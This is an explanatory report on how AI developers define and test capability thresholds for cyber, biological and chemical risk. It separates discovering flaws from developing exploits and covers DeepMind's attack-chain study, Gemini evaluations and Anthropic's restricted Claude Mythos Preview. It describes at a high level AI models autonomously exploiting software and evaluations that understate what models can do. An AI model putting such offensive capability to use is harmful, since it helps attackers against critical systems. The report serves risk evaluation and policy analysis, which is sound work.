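# Capability thresholds in cyber, biology and chemistry: finding a weakness versus completing an attack

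## What a capability threshold is, and the steps it can refer to

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster. A capability threshold is a stated level of such an ability at which a developer or a law requires specified safeguards or other action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes each threshold as something a model could do alone or help a person do that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Almost every large developer has a comparable document, and almost all of these documents cover cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

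An attack in any of these fields takes several steps, and models learn some steps sooner than others. A model may find a flaw in a program but be unable to break in through it, or propose a toxic molecule that its user cannot make. The ability to do some of the steps but not all is a partial capability. Whether it crosses a threshold depends on how the developer worded the threshold.

### Who sets thresholds, and what follows from crossing one

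AI companies mostly define their own capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies that had published them by December 2025. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds. The practice began in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to adopt it. The two official texts that METR quotes alongside the policies leave the wording to the companies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model being assessed has not reached.

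A threshold could measure capability or something else, such as the computing used in training or the risk itself, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training compute is the easiest to measure, but more of it does not always mean more danger. A limit on risk, stated as a likelihood or size of harm, would address the danger directly, but nobody can estimate risk reliably. Most firms chose capability as a compromise because it is more closely related to danger than computing power is and easier to test than risk.

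Crossing a threshold calls for roughly two sorts of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, because a thief who has them can remove the developer's protections. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model by training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring conversations and checking who receives access. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release at its High threshold, and safeguards during development at its Critical threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model. Requiring safeguards earlier makes sense if the danger can arise inside the company, from an insider, a thief or the model's own unintended behaviour. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate to the Critical level.

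None of this happens automatically. A threshold determines when a company has to make a decision and what it has to consider, but it determines less about what the company will decide. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise allows reviewers to consider whether a similar model with weaker protections is already public. The 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists capability thresholds in a table of recommendations for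 the whole industry. These documents also change often. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework.

### The steps of an attack

Security specialists call the sequence of steps in a cyberattack a kill chain. This report divides it into three main parts. The first is discovery, which means finding a weakness such as a software flaw. A flaw unknown to those who could fix it is called a zero-day. The second is exploit development, which means writing code that uses the flaw to make a system do something it should not. During this step, the attacker may obtain an exploit primitive, a building block that gives limited control over a program but is not yet a working attack. The third is the operation inside the network, in which the attacker moves from the first machine to others, gains wider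 permissions and reaches the targeted data or equipment.

In biology, the steps are choosing or devising a harmful agent, acquiring what is needed, producing enough of the agent, preparing it in a usable form, and releasing it. OpenAI tests its models on the same five steps, which it calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A chemical attack follows the same steps, with a toxic compound instead of a living agent.

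The terms discovery and weaponization apply across the fields. Discovery, in the broad sense, means finding a weakness or a harmful possibility, such as a software flaw or a toxic molecule on paper, without the means to use it. Weaponization means turning a discovery into a working means of harm, which in cyber is called exploit development. An end-to-end attack means carrying out every step from a general goal to the harmful effect.

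The value of help with a single step depends on which other steps an actor can already complete. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Every actor starts partway up. A state has laboratories and staff, a criminal group has money and tools, and a lone beginner has very little. AI adds some of the missing rungs, and whether the actor can reach the gate depends on how many are still missing. The same model may therefore be enough for a well-equipped team to get through the gate while leaving a beginner far below it.

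A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, where a model can act directly, so in principle a model could complete every step. In biology and chemistry, some steps require materials, equipment and practical skill. In one experiment that CSIS describes, researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to propose thousands of genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Experts still had to filter the designs, have the DNA made for nearly 300 of them, and screen the results in a laboratory, where they recovered 16 working viruses.

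### Novices, experts and hardened targets

Many thresholds refer to uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Novice uplift is help to people with little training in the field. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, while G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, describes a person with only introductory biology. Expert uplift is help to people who already have advanced training, which Microsoft specifies as doctoral-level education. A model can provide one kind of uplift without the other. For example, a thorough explanation of standard laboratory work may greatly improve a beginner's chances without helping an expert, while an original design may be useful only to an expert.

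Uplift also has to be measured against a baseline, and the companies use different ones. OpenAI compares its models in biology and chemistry with the tools available in 2021. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, and Amazon with other publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search. If the baseline is fixed, the measured uplift grows as models improve. If the baseline includes whatever is public at the time, each new release by a competitor can shrink the measured uplift, and a model could stay under the threshold merely because competitors had already released similarly capable models. There is also no agreed size at which uplift becomes "significant", "meaningful" or "material", the adjectives the policies use. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to use judgment. It adds that the frameworks mostly concern low-skilled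 attackers and seldom discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, who may be capable of the greatest harm.

Cyber thresholds often also specify the kind of target. A hardened target is a well-maintained system with modern defences that is hard to break into. Breaking into one shows much more capability than breaking into a neglected server, although here too the Forum finds limited agreement on what counts as good protection. Meta gives the example of a corporate network that has every software update installed and requires more than a password to log in.

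### What counts as evidence

Developers cannot test whether a model has reached a threshold by having it attack a real hospital or work with a real pathogen, so most of the evidence is indirect. A proxy test is a task whose score stands in for the dangerous ability, such as answering questions about laboratory problems or breaking into a practice program to retrieve hidden text. Proxy tests need few enough resources to be run on every model. OpenAI decides in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. One known problem with proxy tests is that the answers may have appeared in the model's training data. Another is that once models score near the maximum, the test no longer shows which is stronger.

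More realistic tests cost more. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. These networks often have no defenders, which makes them easier to attack than real ones. In a controlled trial, researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare the results. This measures uplift directly, whereas a test of the model alone can only suggest it. In expert assessment, specialists probe a model by hand or read its answers and judge whether they would help. OpenAI uses such evidence, including laboratory studies, to check its automated scores. The Frontier Model Forum advises against basing a decision on any single test and admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

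A rule-out is a finding, based on tests, that a model does not reach a threshold. It is the hardest result to obtain, because one successful break-in proves that a model can break in, while a hundred failures may show only that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do with more effort, better tools or more computing power. To narrow this gap, OpenAI tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, at their strongest settings and with the best supporting software it has. It still treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability.

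As models improve, it has been getting harder to rule out that they have crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confident rule-outs were becoming difficult and the assessments "more subjective than we would like". The same difficulty applies to thresholds in cyber, biology and chemistry. Besides deciding that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, a developer may conclude that it cannot rule this out. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, and it tightened security and paused some internal work while testing continued. When a company must act can matter as much as how the threshold is worded. It might have to act only once it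 has shown that a model is dangerous, or as soon as it can no longer show that the model is not.

### Three ways to word a threshold

A developer can define a threshold by a single step of an attack. A hypothetical example is "The model can find previously unknown flaws in widely used software." Such a threshold is comparatively easy to test, and a model will reach it early, but reaching it doesn't show whether anyone could use the flaws to do harm. Only parts of real policies come close to this kind of threshold. For example, one of the illustrative levels given by Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, is a tenfold fall in what it costs a malicious expert to discover new zero-days.

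A threshold based on the end-to-end attack might be worded, "Told only which company to attack, the model can break into its well-defended network and halt its operations without human help." One of Meta's thresholds is of this type, a fully automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. Evaluators can test something close to this on a good cyber range. In biology, nobody is allowed to run the equivalent test, so evaluators have to piece together an answer from separate steps.

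Finally, a threshold can name the harm, as in "The model makes an attack that kills more than a thousand people substantially more likely." Google's cyber threshold is of this kind. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add "expected harm at severe scale". Such a threshold still applies when the harm comes about in a way nobody foresaw. But testing the model alone cannot show whether it has reached the threshold. Somebody has to estimate how many people would try an attack, what else they would need and how well the defenders would respond.

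Many actual thresholds mix these types, which can hide the step that matters. According to the Frontier Model Forum, nearly every member company treats the discovery of "zero-day exploits" as a major marker. That phrase combines two steps, discovering a flaw and writing an exploit for it. Amazon's cyber threshold and another of Meta's require both steps, so a model that found hundreds of serious flaws but could exploit none of them would stay below both thresholds.

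### Why the place of the threshold matters

Discovery is dual-use, meaning that the same work can serve good or bad ends. Programmers and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it, and defenders sometimes write exploits too, to confirm that a flaw is serious. CSIS reports that AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 repairs in a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. In biology, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, contributed to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and OpenAI says the abilities it tracks in biology and chemistry also unlock cures. A threshold at the discovery step would therefore restrict many people who repair systems or develop medicines, and relatively few attackers.

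Setting the threshold at a completed attack avoids burdening those people, but safeguards may then come too late, because they take time to build and test. If a developer starts on them only after evaluators have seen a model complete an entire attack, the elicitation gap means the model could probably have done so earlier, perhaps after its release. An attacker who can supply the remaining steps also does not need a model that can carry out the whole attack.

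One answer is to set a separate threshold for a partial capability, which would call for action before an end-to-end attack is possible. The action could be mild, such as closer monitoring or further tests. Some existing arrangements are similar but not the same. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly ahead of its main ones, to warn that a model may cross a main threshold before the next full assessment. These depend on how close the model is to the main level, regardless of which steps it has mastered. In April 2026 Google also added a lower "tracked" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is defined by a smaller harm, "significant but not severe". It has no tracked level for cyber.

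The case for a separate trigger may be stronger in some fields than in others. In biology, someone with a harmful design must still make purchases, get equipment and do laboratory work before using it, and society can add other barriers, such as having companies that make DNA screen customers and orders. In cyber, the steps after finding a weakness are mostly more computer work, which a slightly better model, or the same model with better tools, may be able to do.

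## Measuring each step: Google DeepMind's study of attack chains

Setting a threshold at one step of an attack requires knowing how good models are at each step. Most cyber tests before 2025 could not show this. Evaluators gave a model a collection of security puzzles and counted how many it solved, but the total did not show which part of a real attack had become easier. In March 2025, eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), an early and unusually full attempt to rate a model stage by stage. They started from real attacks and worked out where AI could save the attacker the most.

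### Choosing what to test

The researchers used a seven-stage kill chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin. In it, an attacker scouts the target, prepares the tools, delivers them, exploits a flaw, installs a backdoor, controls the system remotely and carries out the attack's goal, such as stealing data.

To see where attackers were already turning to AI, the team examined more than 12,000 attempts to use it in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued across more than 20 countries. Many were requests for routine help, such as reading up on publicly reported flaws, making fraudulent emails more persuasive, or picking out the sensitive files in a large store of documents. The team's sources included the Gemini activity of hacking groups that Google already knew about, so the data probably include less about attackers who were unidentified or used other companies'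 models.

The researchers used this record and databases of past incidents to choose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a service until it fails), secretly intercepting communications, two common ways of exploiting website flaws, and attacks that use a zero-day. They favoured types that were frequent, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion suits an early-warning test but makes the set a poor sample of cybercrime in general.

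They then looked for bottlenecks in these types of attack, meaning the stages that require the most time, effort or knowledge from an attacker. They took some of their evidence from detailed breach timelines held by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. They also asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage of historical attacks was compared with the others. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that such estimates are subjective and depend on context.

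The DeepMind researchers thought the main danger of AI was a collapse in the cost of the stages that had limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. They proposed measuring this the way statisticians measure inflation, by pricing the same basket of goods each year. Evaluators could price a fixed set of attacks and rate each new model by how much it lowered the cost. The approach has since gained support in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to map the stages of an attack and identify those where a model's help would be necessary or a large advantage.

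The tests were 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds security evaluations. Pattern Labs had never published them, so a model could not have learned the answers in training. In each challenge, the model received a goal, a description of the system and a way to type commands, and had to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Some challenges involved breaking into a single machine, while others required the model to avoid detection or to combine several skills in a simulated network.

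### What a model could do in early 2025

The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50. It managed both of the trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 of medium difficulty and one of the 12 hard ones. By skill, the results were uneven:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Staying hidden and adapting to defences | 40% |
| Developing malicious software | 30% |
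| Gathering information about the target | 11% |
| Exploiting flaws | 6% |

The model often failed because it mistyped commands or invented options that didn't exist, and in a task with many steps one such mistake could ruin the whole attempt. It also tended to fall back on generic strategies and to keep trying small variations of an idea that had already failed. The researchers suspected that it did better at staying hidden because those challenges required fewer long sequences of error-free commands. If so, part of the 40% reflects the format of the test rather than skill at stealth.

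The model did worst at the step that had received the most attention. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) noted in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, a shorter account of the work, that existing evaluations often overlooked how attackers hide and keep long-term access to a system, although AI might be particularly effective in those areas. The researchers concluded that models of the time could help attackers work faster and on a larger scale, but were unlikely to give them breakthrough abilities.

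The scores are now out of date as a measurement of AI, though the method has held up better. Even at the time, the scores probably underestimated AI's abilities, because the team allowed only 30 commands per challenge.

### Why the hardest step matters most

Simple arithmetic with invented figures illustrates the case for concentrating on bottlenecks. Suppose an attacker has a 0.9 chance of finding a usable flaw, a 0.2 chance of turning it into a working exploit, and a 0.5 chance of completing the operation inside the network, where each chance assumes the previous steps succeeded. The attack needs all three steps, so its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9%. A model that made discovery certain would raise this only to 10%, while one that instead raised the chance of exploit development from 0.2 to 0.8 would raise it to 36%.

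In general, perfecting a step that already succeeds with chance *p* multiplies the chance of the whole attack by 1/*p*, which here is 1.1 for discovery and 5 for exploit development. Rodriguez and colleagues reasoned in costs, which add up instead of multiplying, but the conclusion is similar. If (again with invented figures) discovery takes 5 days, exploit development 70 and the operation 25, halving the time for discovery saves 2.5 of the 100 days, while halving the time for exploit development saves 35.

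On these numbers, a model that is very good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them looks fairly harmless, and a developer could reasonably save its strictest safeguards for exploit development. But there are two reasons to be wary of the example. The first is that the hardest step changes, so a threshold tied to this year's hardest step may cover the wrong one next year. Once exploit development succeeds 80% of the time, operating inside the network becomes the hardest step, and perfecting it would double the attacker's chances from 36% to 72%.

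The figures also depend on the attacker. A team of experienced exploit writers might have a 0.9 chance of succeeding at exploit development but only a 0.2 chance at discovery, because searching a large program for an unknown flaw can take experts months. A model that could only find flaws would help such a team a great deal. So the bottleneck argument by itself favours a threshold at whichever step is holding back the attackers one is most worried about, which could be discovery or exploit development.

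### What happens when a model finds many flaws

The calculation above also treats discovery as either a success or a failure. A good flaw-finder may return a hundred flaws, which changes the odds that the next step succeeds.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that each flaw has a 2% chance of becoming a working exploit. The chance that none of *n* flaws becomes one is 0.98 to the power of *n*. An attacker whose skill at writing exploits stays the same therefore has an 18% chance of at least one working exploit with ten flaws and an 87% chance with 100.

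The same effect can undo the bottleneck argument in the three-step attack. If a model finds five flaws every time, and each has an independent 0.2 chance of becoming an exploit, the chance of getting at least one exploit is 67% and the chance of completing the attack is 34%. Quadrupling the success rate of exploit development would help the attacker only slightly more. Perfecting discovery looked useless earlier only because finding a hundred flaws was treated as no better than finding one.

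All of this assumes that the chances are independent, meaning that failing to exploit one flaw doesn't make failure with the next more likely. Often it does. The flaws may all be in the same program, behind the same modern defence, and an attacker who can't get past that defence will fail with every flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the defence stops everything, and that otherwise each flaw has a 4% chance of becoming an exploit. The average per flaw is still 2%, but 100 flaws now give only a 49% chance of success instead of 87%. In the extreme case, where an attacker can exploit either all of the flaws or none, finding more of them adds nothing. The volume argument is therefore weaker for a single hardened target than for many unrelated programs.

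The 2% may not stay constant either. A model may find the most promising flaws first and then return hundreds of trivial ones, or several reports may describe the same mistake. Each attempt takes time and computing power, and defenders may repair a flaw before an attacker tries it. But what attackers learn from one flaw may help with the next, and two flaws that are useless alone sometimes work together, in which case the simple calculation understates the danger.

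It also matters whether the attacker needs a particular exploit to work. A criminal group looking for money can use whichever of 100 flaws proves exploitable and attack whoever runs that software, but a spy who needs one ministry's files has to find a flaw in software that the ministry uses. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish uplift in capability, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from uplift in throughput, which increases the speed and scale of attacks. Finding many flaws mostly increases throughput, which helps attackers who can accept any target more than those who need a specific one.

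### How Google words its cyber level

Google's cyber threshold, one of its "critical capability levels", depends on how much expected harm a model's help would add and doesn't mention any step of an attack. In principle, this covers both arguments. Expected harm depends on how often attacks succeed and how many people attempt them, so help with a bottleneck counts, and so does help finding large numbers of flaws.

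Once a model reaches the threshold, Google can offer it to outsiders only after a review of the remaining risk. The company must support that review with a safety case, a written argument, open to challenge, for why the risk is acceptable. It does not require the same review for use by its own staff. Google also recommends protecting the model's weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It accepts that states might want to steal such a model but does not recommend stronger protection, arguing that automated defences could reduce the harm from a theft and that higher security would slow innovation.

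Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new model, and repeats it for later versions only if they are materially more capable. The alert threshold covers the gap between assessments. When a model reaches it, Google's staff, with outside experts if needed, examine how near the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually includes some safeguards. If they find that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, they may raise the alert threshold instead.

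### What Gemini 3 Pro did at single steps and whole attacks

Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, set off the alert without reaching the critical level. It did much better on individual tasks than on complete attacks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two sets of challenges, both built on the approach of Rodriguez and colleagues. The older set contains 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and each tests one bottleneck task, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard ones, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 challenges in the newer set, which simulate complete attacks and can require the model to scout a network, exploit a flaw, map out what lies behind it and then exploit another.

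Google scored these tests generously, giving the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counting one success as a solution. With 200 independent attempts, a model that succeeded only 2% of the time would still solve a challenge in 98 cases out of 100. The 11 out of 12 therefore measures what the model could do at its best and doesn't show that it was reliable. The zero is stronger evidence because the scoring was so generous. Two of the 11 successes used shortcuts that the designers hadn't intended, but Google's experts counted them after reading the records and judging that the model could probably have solved both in the proper way. The model also had far more attempts and software support than in the 2025 study, so the rise from one hard challenge to 11 is partly due to better testing.

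The alert threshold is meant to indicate how close a model is to the critical level, but Gemini 3 Pro crossed it by doing well on single tasks while failing every test of a complete attack. The alert therefore worked much like a separate trigger for partial capability, although Google has not said which step sets it off and may move the threshold. Google's response was fairly mild, as it kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution and released the model. The Gemini 2.5 models had already set off the same alert.

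The model's score of zero out of 13 may not have been enough to rule out the critical level. Google called the results preliminary, and its experts made the final judgment from the evidence as a whole. Outside testers found that the model was quicker than people at some well-defined tasks but still struggled with hard ones. The critical level concerns uplift, though, and a model can help a person greatly without completing an attack alone. If Gemini 3 Pro failed each complete attack at only one step, a competent person could perhaps have completed that step. To rule that out, Google would need to show how far the model got, or how much time it saved an attacker. The 2025 study had proposed measuring such time savings, along with how easily a model could repeat a task against many targets, but a count of solved challenges measures neither.

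When Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it says so and applies matching safeguards. It did this in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and later concluded that the model had not reached that level. Gemini 3 Pro did not even set off the alert in that field, but by then Google had revised its method to put more weight on expected real-world harm and less on capability alone. The different result may therefore reflect the change in method as well as differences between the models.

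### From Gemini 3.1 to Gemini 4

The next model received the same cyber rating. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published documents, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model has stronger cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro, and that they pass the alert threshold but not the critical level. Because several models in a row have set off the alert, it no longer distinguishes between them. To tell them apart, Google would have to look at harder tests or add a lower level for cyber, like the one it already has for chemical and biological weapons.

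Google changed how it released its models with Gemini 4. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the company offered Argon first to a selected group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google also announced that Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment against the critical cyber level, testing by outside groups, and separate tests of whether the cyber safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them.

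The restricted launch shows that Google gives access to a model's cyber skills selectively, starting with defenders. It doesn't show that Argon reached the critical level, because Google's framework allows small releases to trusted testers without a full assessment if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. The hospital flaw doesn't show this either, because finding it was only discovery.

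Four weeks after that launch, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a still stronger model and advertised its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". Long-horizon ability means staying on task through many steps, which Gemini 3 Pro had needed to do in the 13 complete attacks. Its score of zero on those attacks in November 2025 is a poor guide to what Google's models can do a year later.

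## Finding flaws and exploiting them: Claude Mythos Preview

Gemini 3 Pro could carry out many individual steps of an attack but not a complete attack, and Google released it with its existing safeguards. Five months later, on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the general public, largely because the model had become very good at one step, exploit development. Anthropic's Project Glasswing program gave access, for defensive work only, to a limited group of companies and open-source developers who maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair critical systems before models of similar ability became common.

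### A restriction that no threshold required

Anthropic gave its reasons in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. In tests, Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and the company reasoned that the same skills would speed up attacks if everyone had them. Six weeks later, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could find complex flaws, but that they were most worried about its ability to turn flaws into exploit primitives and combine those into complete chains. They call such a chain "end-to-end", but it only takes over a program or a machine. To complete an end-to-end attack, the attacker must still get through the network to the data or equipment.

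Anthropic's main safety policy did not require the restriction. According to a footnote in the card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's tests under that policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, while cyber has a separate chapter. A second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, rates cyber risk in two tiers, but it probably did not require the restriction either, because Anthropic later placed a slightly stronger model, Mythos 5, in the lower tier.

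This could be read as a failure of the policy, since the model's most alarming new ability fell outside the policy's thresholds, or as a sign that the company doesn't need a threshold to act. Either way, outsiders had little information about the restriction. When a company sets a threshold in advance, outsiders know what will trigger a restriction and what has to happen before the company lifts it. Here, Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview in April without violating its scaling policy, and nobody outside the company could say how long the restriction would last.

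### Two exploits against 181

In March, Anthropic described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview is much better at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partial control in 29 more cases.

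The second model started from flaws that the first had found, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about discovery but isolates exploit development unusually well. It also makes both models look more capable than they would be in a real attack, because the test reproduced only part of the browser, without several layers of defence that an attacker would have to get past, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws in its next version.

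Outside this test, Carlini and colleagues report exploits against fully defended systems, some chaining as many as four flaws. Most of the affected software was still unpatched in April, so they withheld the details and published digital fingerprints of the documents so that others can later confirm that the findings existed at the time. They also describe Anthropic engineers without security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. That suggests a large uplift for novices, but Carlini and colleagues don't say how many such requests failed.

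In May, Cheng and colleagues reported results on three tests with known flaws:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome | Full control of the engine with 21 | None for any other model with the same software; 2 for one model with its developer's own tools |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws in widely used software | 157 exploits of the assigned flaw | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
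| SCONE-bench, 12 flaws in programs that hold cryptocurrency | All 12, in simulation | No other model managed all 12 |

Academic researchers led the work on the first two tests, and Anthropic built the third with partners. Anthropic ran its own models on all three. The ExploitBench row is the best supported because the test's developers checked the results and transcripts.

In April 2026, even this model still found flaws in some hardened targets that it could not exploit. It scanned the core of the Linux operating system several thousand times and found a number of flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. It did write exploits that give full control to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine.

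### Seven months ahead of trend

All of these results came from the company that had made the decision, and some security experts suspected marketing. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper assesses discovery and exploit development separately and reaches different conclusions about them.

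For exploit development, the group combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model builds exploits, though a few involve simulated networks and one concerns defence. The group then fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), so its April score was roughly what the line reaches in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5 months).

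The intervals are wide and overlap slightly, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead is much less certain than whether it has one. Earlier comparisons had found the two models about equal. Epoch AI attributes this to some testers using an early internal version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Project Glasswing received, and others relying on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

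Much of the jump comes from four benchmarks, including the three in the table above, so the index is not fully independent of Anthropic's own measurements. Epoch AI also made some judgment calls. For example, ExploitGym's designers estimated that an attacker could fully exploit only 60–70% of its flaws under the test's default conditions, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. On that scale, 157 successes are about 27% of what was possible. Epoch AI reports that its results hardly change for any ceiling of 50% or more.

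### Did the model find more, or did people search more?

Epoch AI could not build a similar index for discovery because no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough, so it used public records of software flaws instead. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded flaws rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise began just as Mythos Preview arrived. Epoch AI expected the totals to grow because flaws often enter the records weeks after they are discovered.

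Funding for these searches rose when the model arrived, so the timing is weaker evidence than it looks. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort called Daybreak. An organisation that pays for ten times as much searching may find several times as many flaws with the model it already had. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. The run that found the worst flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

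Telling the two explanations apart would require running an older model on the same code with the same budget, a comparison the public records can't provide. Epoch AI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that the size of its advance over earlier models was unclear.

AISLE, a startup that sells AI tools for finding flaws, argued that the advance was small. It took two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and asked eight cheaper models about them. All eight recognised the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, but only one fully identified the subtler flaw in OpenBSD. AISLE had also made the task much easier by showing each model the relevant piece of code with hints about what to look for, whereas Mythos Preview had started from the whole program. When Semgrep, another security company, pointed several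 models, including Opus 4.6, at the right files without hints, none found either flaw.

AISLE replied that software can do the narrowing down. In a later experiment, it built a system that first picked out suspicious pieces of code, and cheap models then found the FreeBSD flaw again. The company did not report the same for the OpenBSD flaw. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the ability comes from the model or from the tools around it. AISLE has a commercial interest in the answer being the tools, but its point matters for any threshold on discovery. If good tools let a cheap model get the same result, many models may already be past such a threshold, including some that anyone can download. AISLE did not test whether the cheap models could build working exploits.

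The developers of curl, a program that huge numbers of other programs use to transfer data, reported the most disappointing result. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, and other AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in it. The result could mean either that Mythos Preview was no better than those tools or that they had left little to find.

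Evidence from Firefox, a far larger and more complicated program, suggests the opposite. Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in April. Mozilla considered it as good as elite researchers, although it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. This result is impressive but has the same weakness as the public records, because Mozilla did not run an older model as intensively for comparison.

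### Two skills that come apart in tests

Better evidence came from an internal Anthropic test named after OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that checks open-source software automatically. The model must find a flaw in one of about 830 targets without any hint, then get as far as it can towards an exploit. Epoch AI thought this might be the closest thing to a discovery test that had not become too easy. The figures below come from two Anthropic *System Cards* (both 2026), one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and the other for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The last column shows the Firefox test again, in a version with 250 attempts per model.

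| Model | OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw that crashes the program | OSS-Fuzz: hijacked the program completely | Firefox: working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% of targets | none | 8.8% of attempts |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 targets | 70.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

Mythos Preview found crashes on about a quarter more targets than Opus 4.8, but it turned Firefox flaws into exploits eight times as often. In later models, discovery barely improved while exploit development kept improving. Discovery's plateau near 80% may reflect a limit of the test, if the remaining targets are too hard. Still, with every model tested on the same targets, the results in the table support Epoch AI's view that the larger jump was in exploit development.

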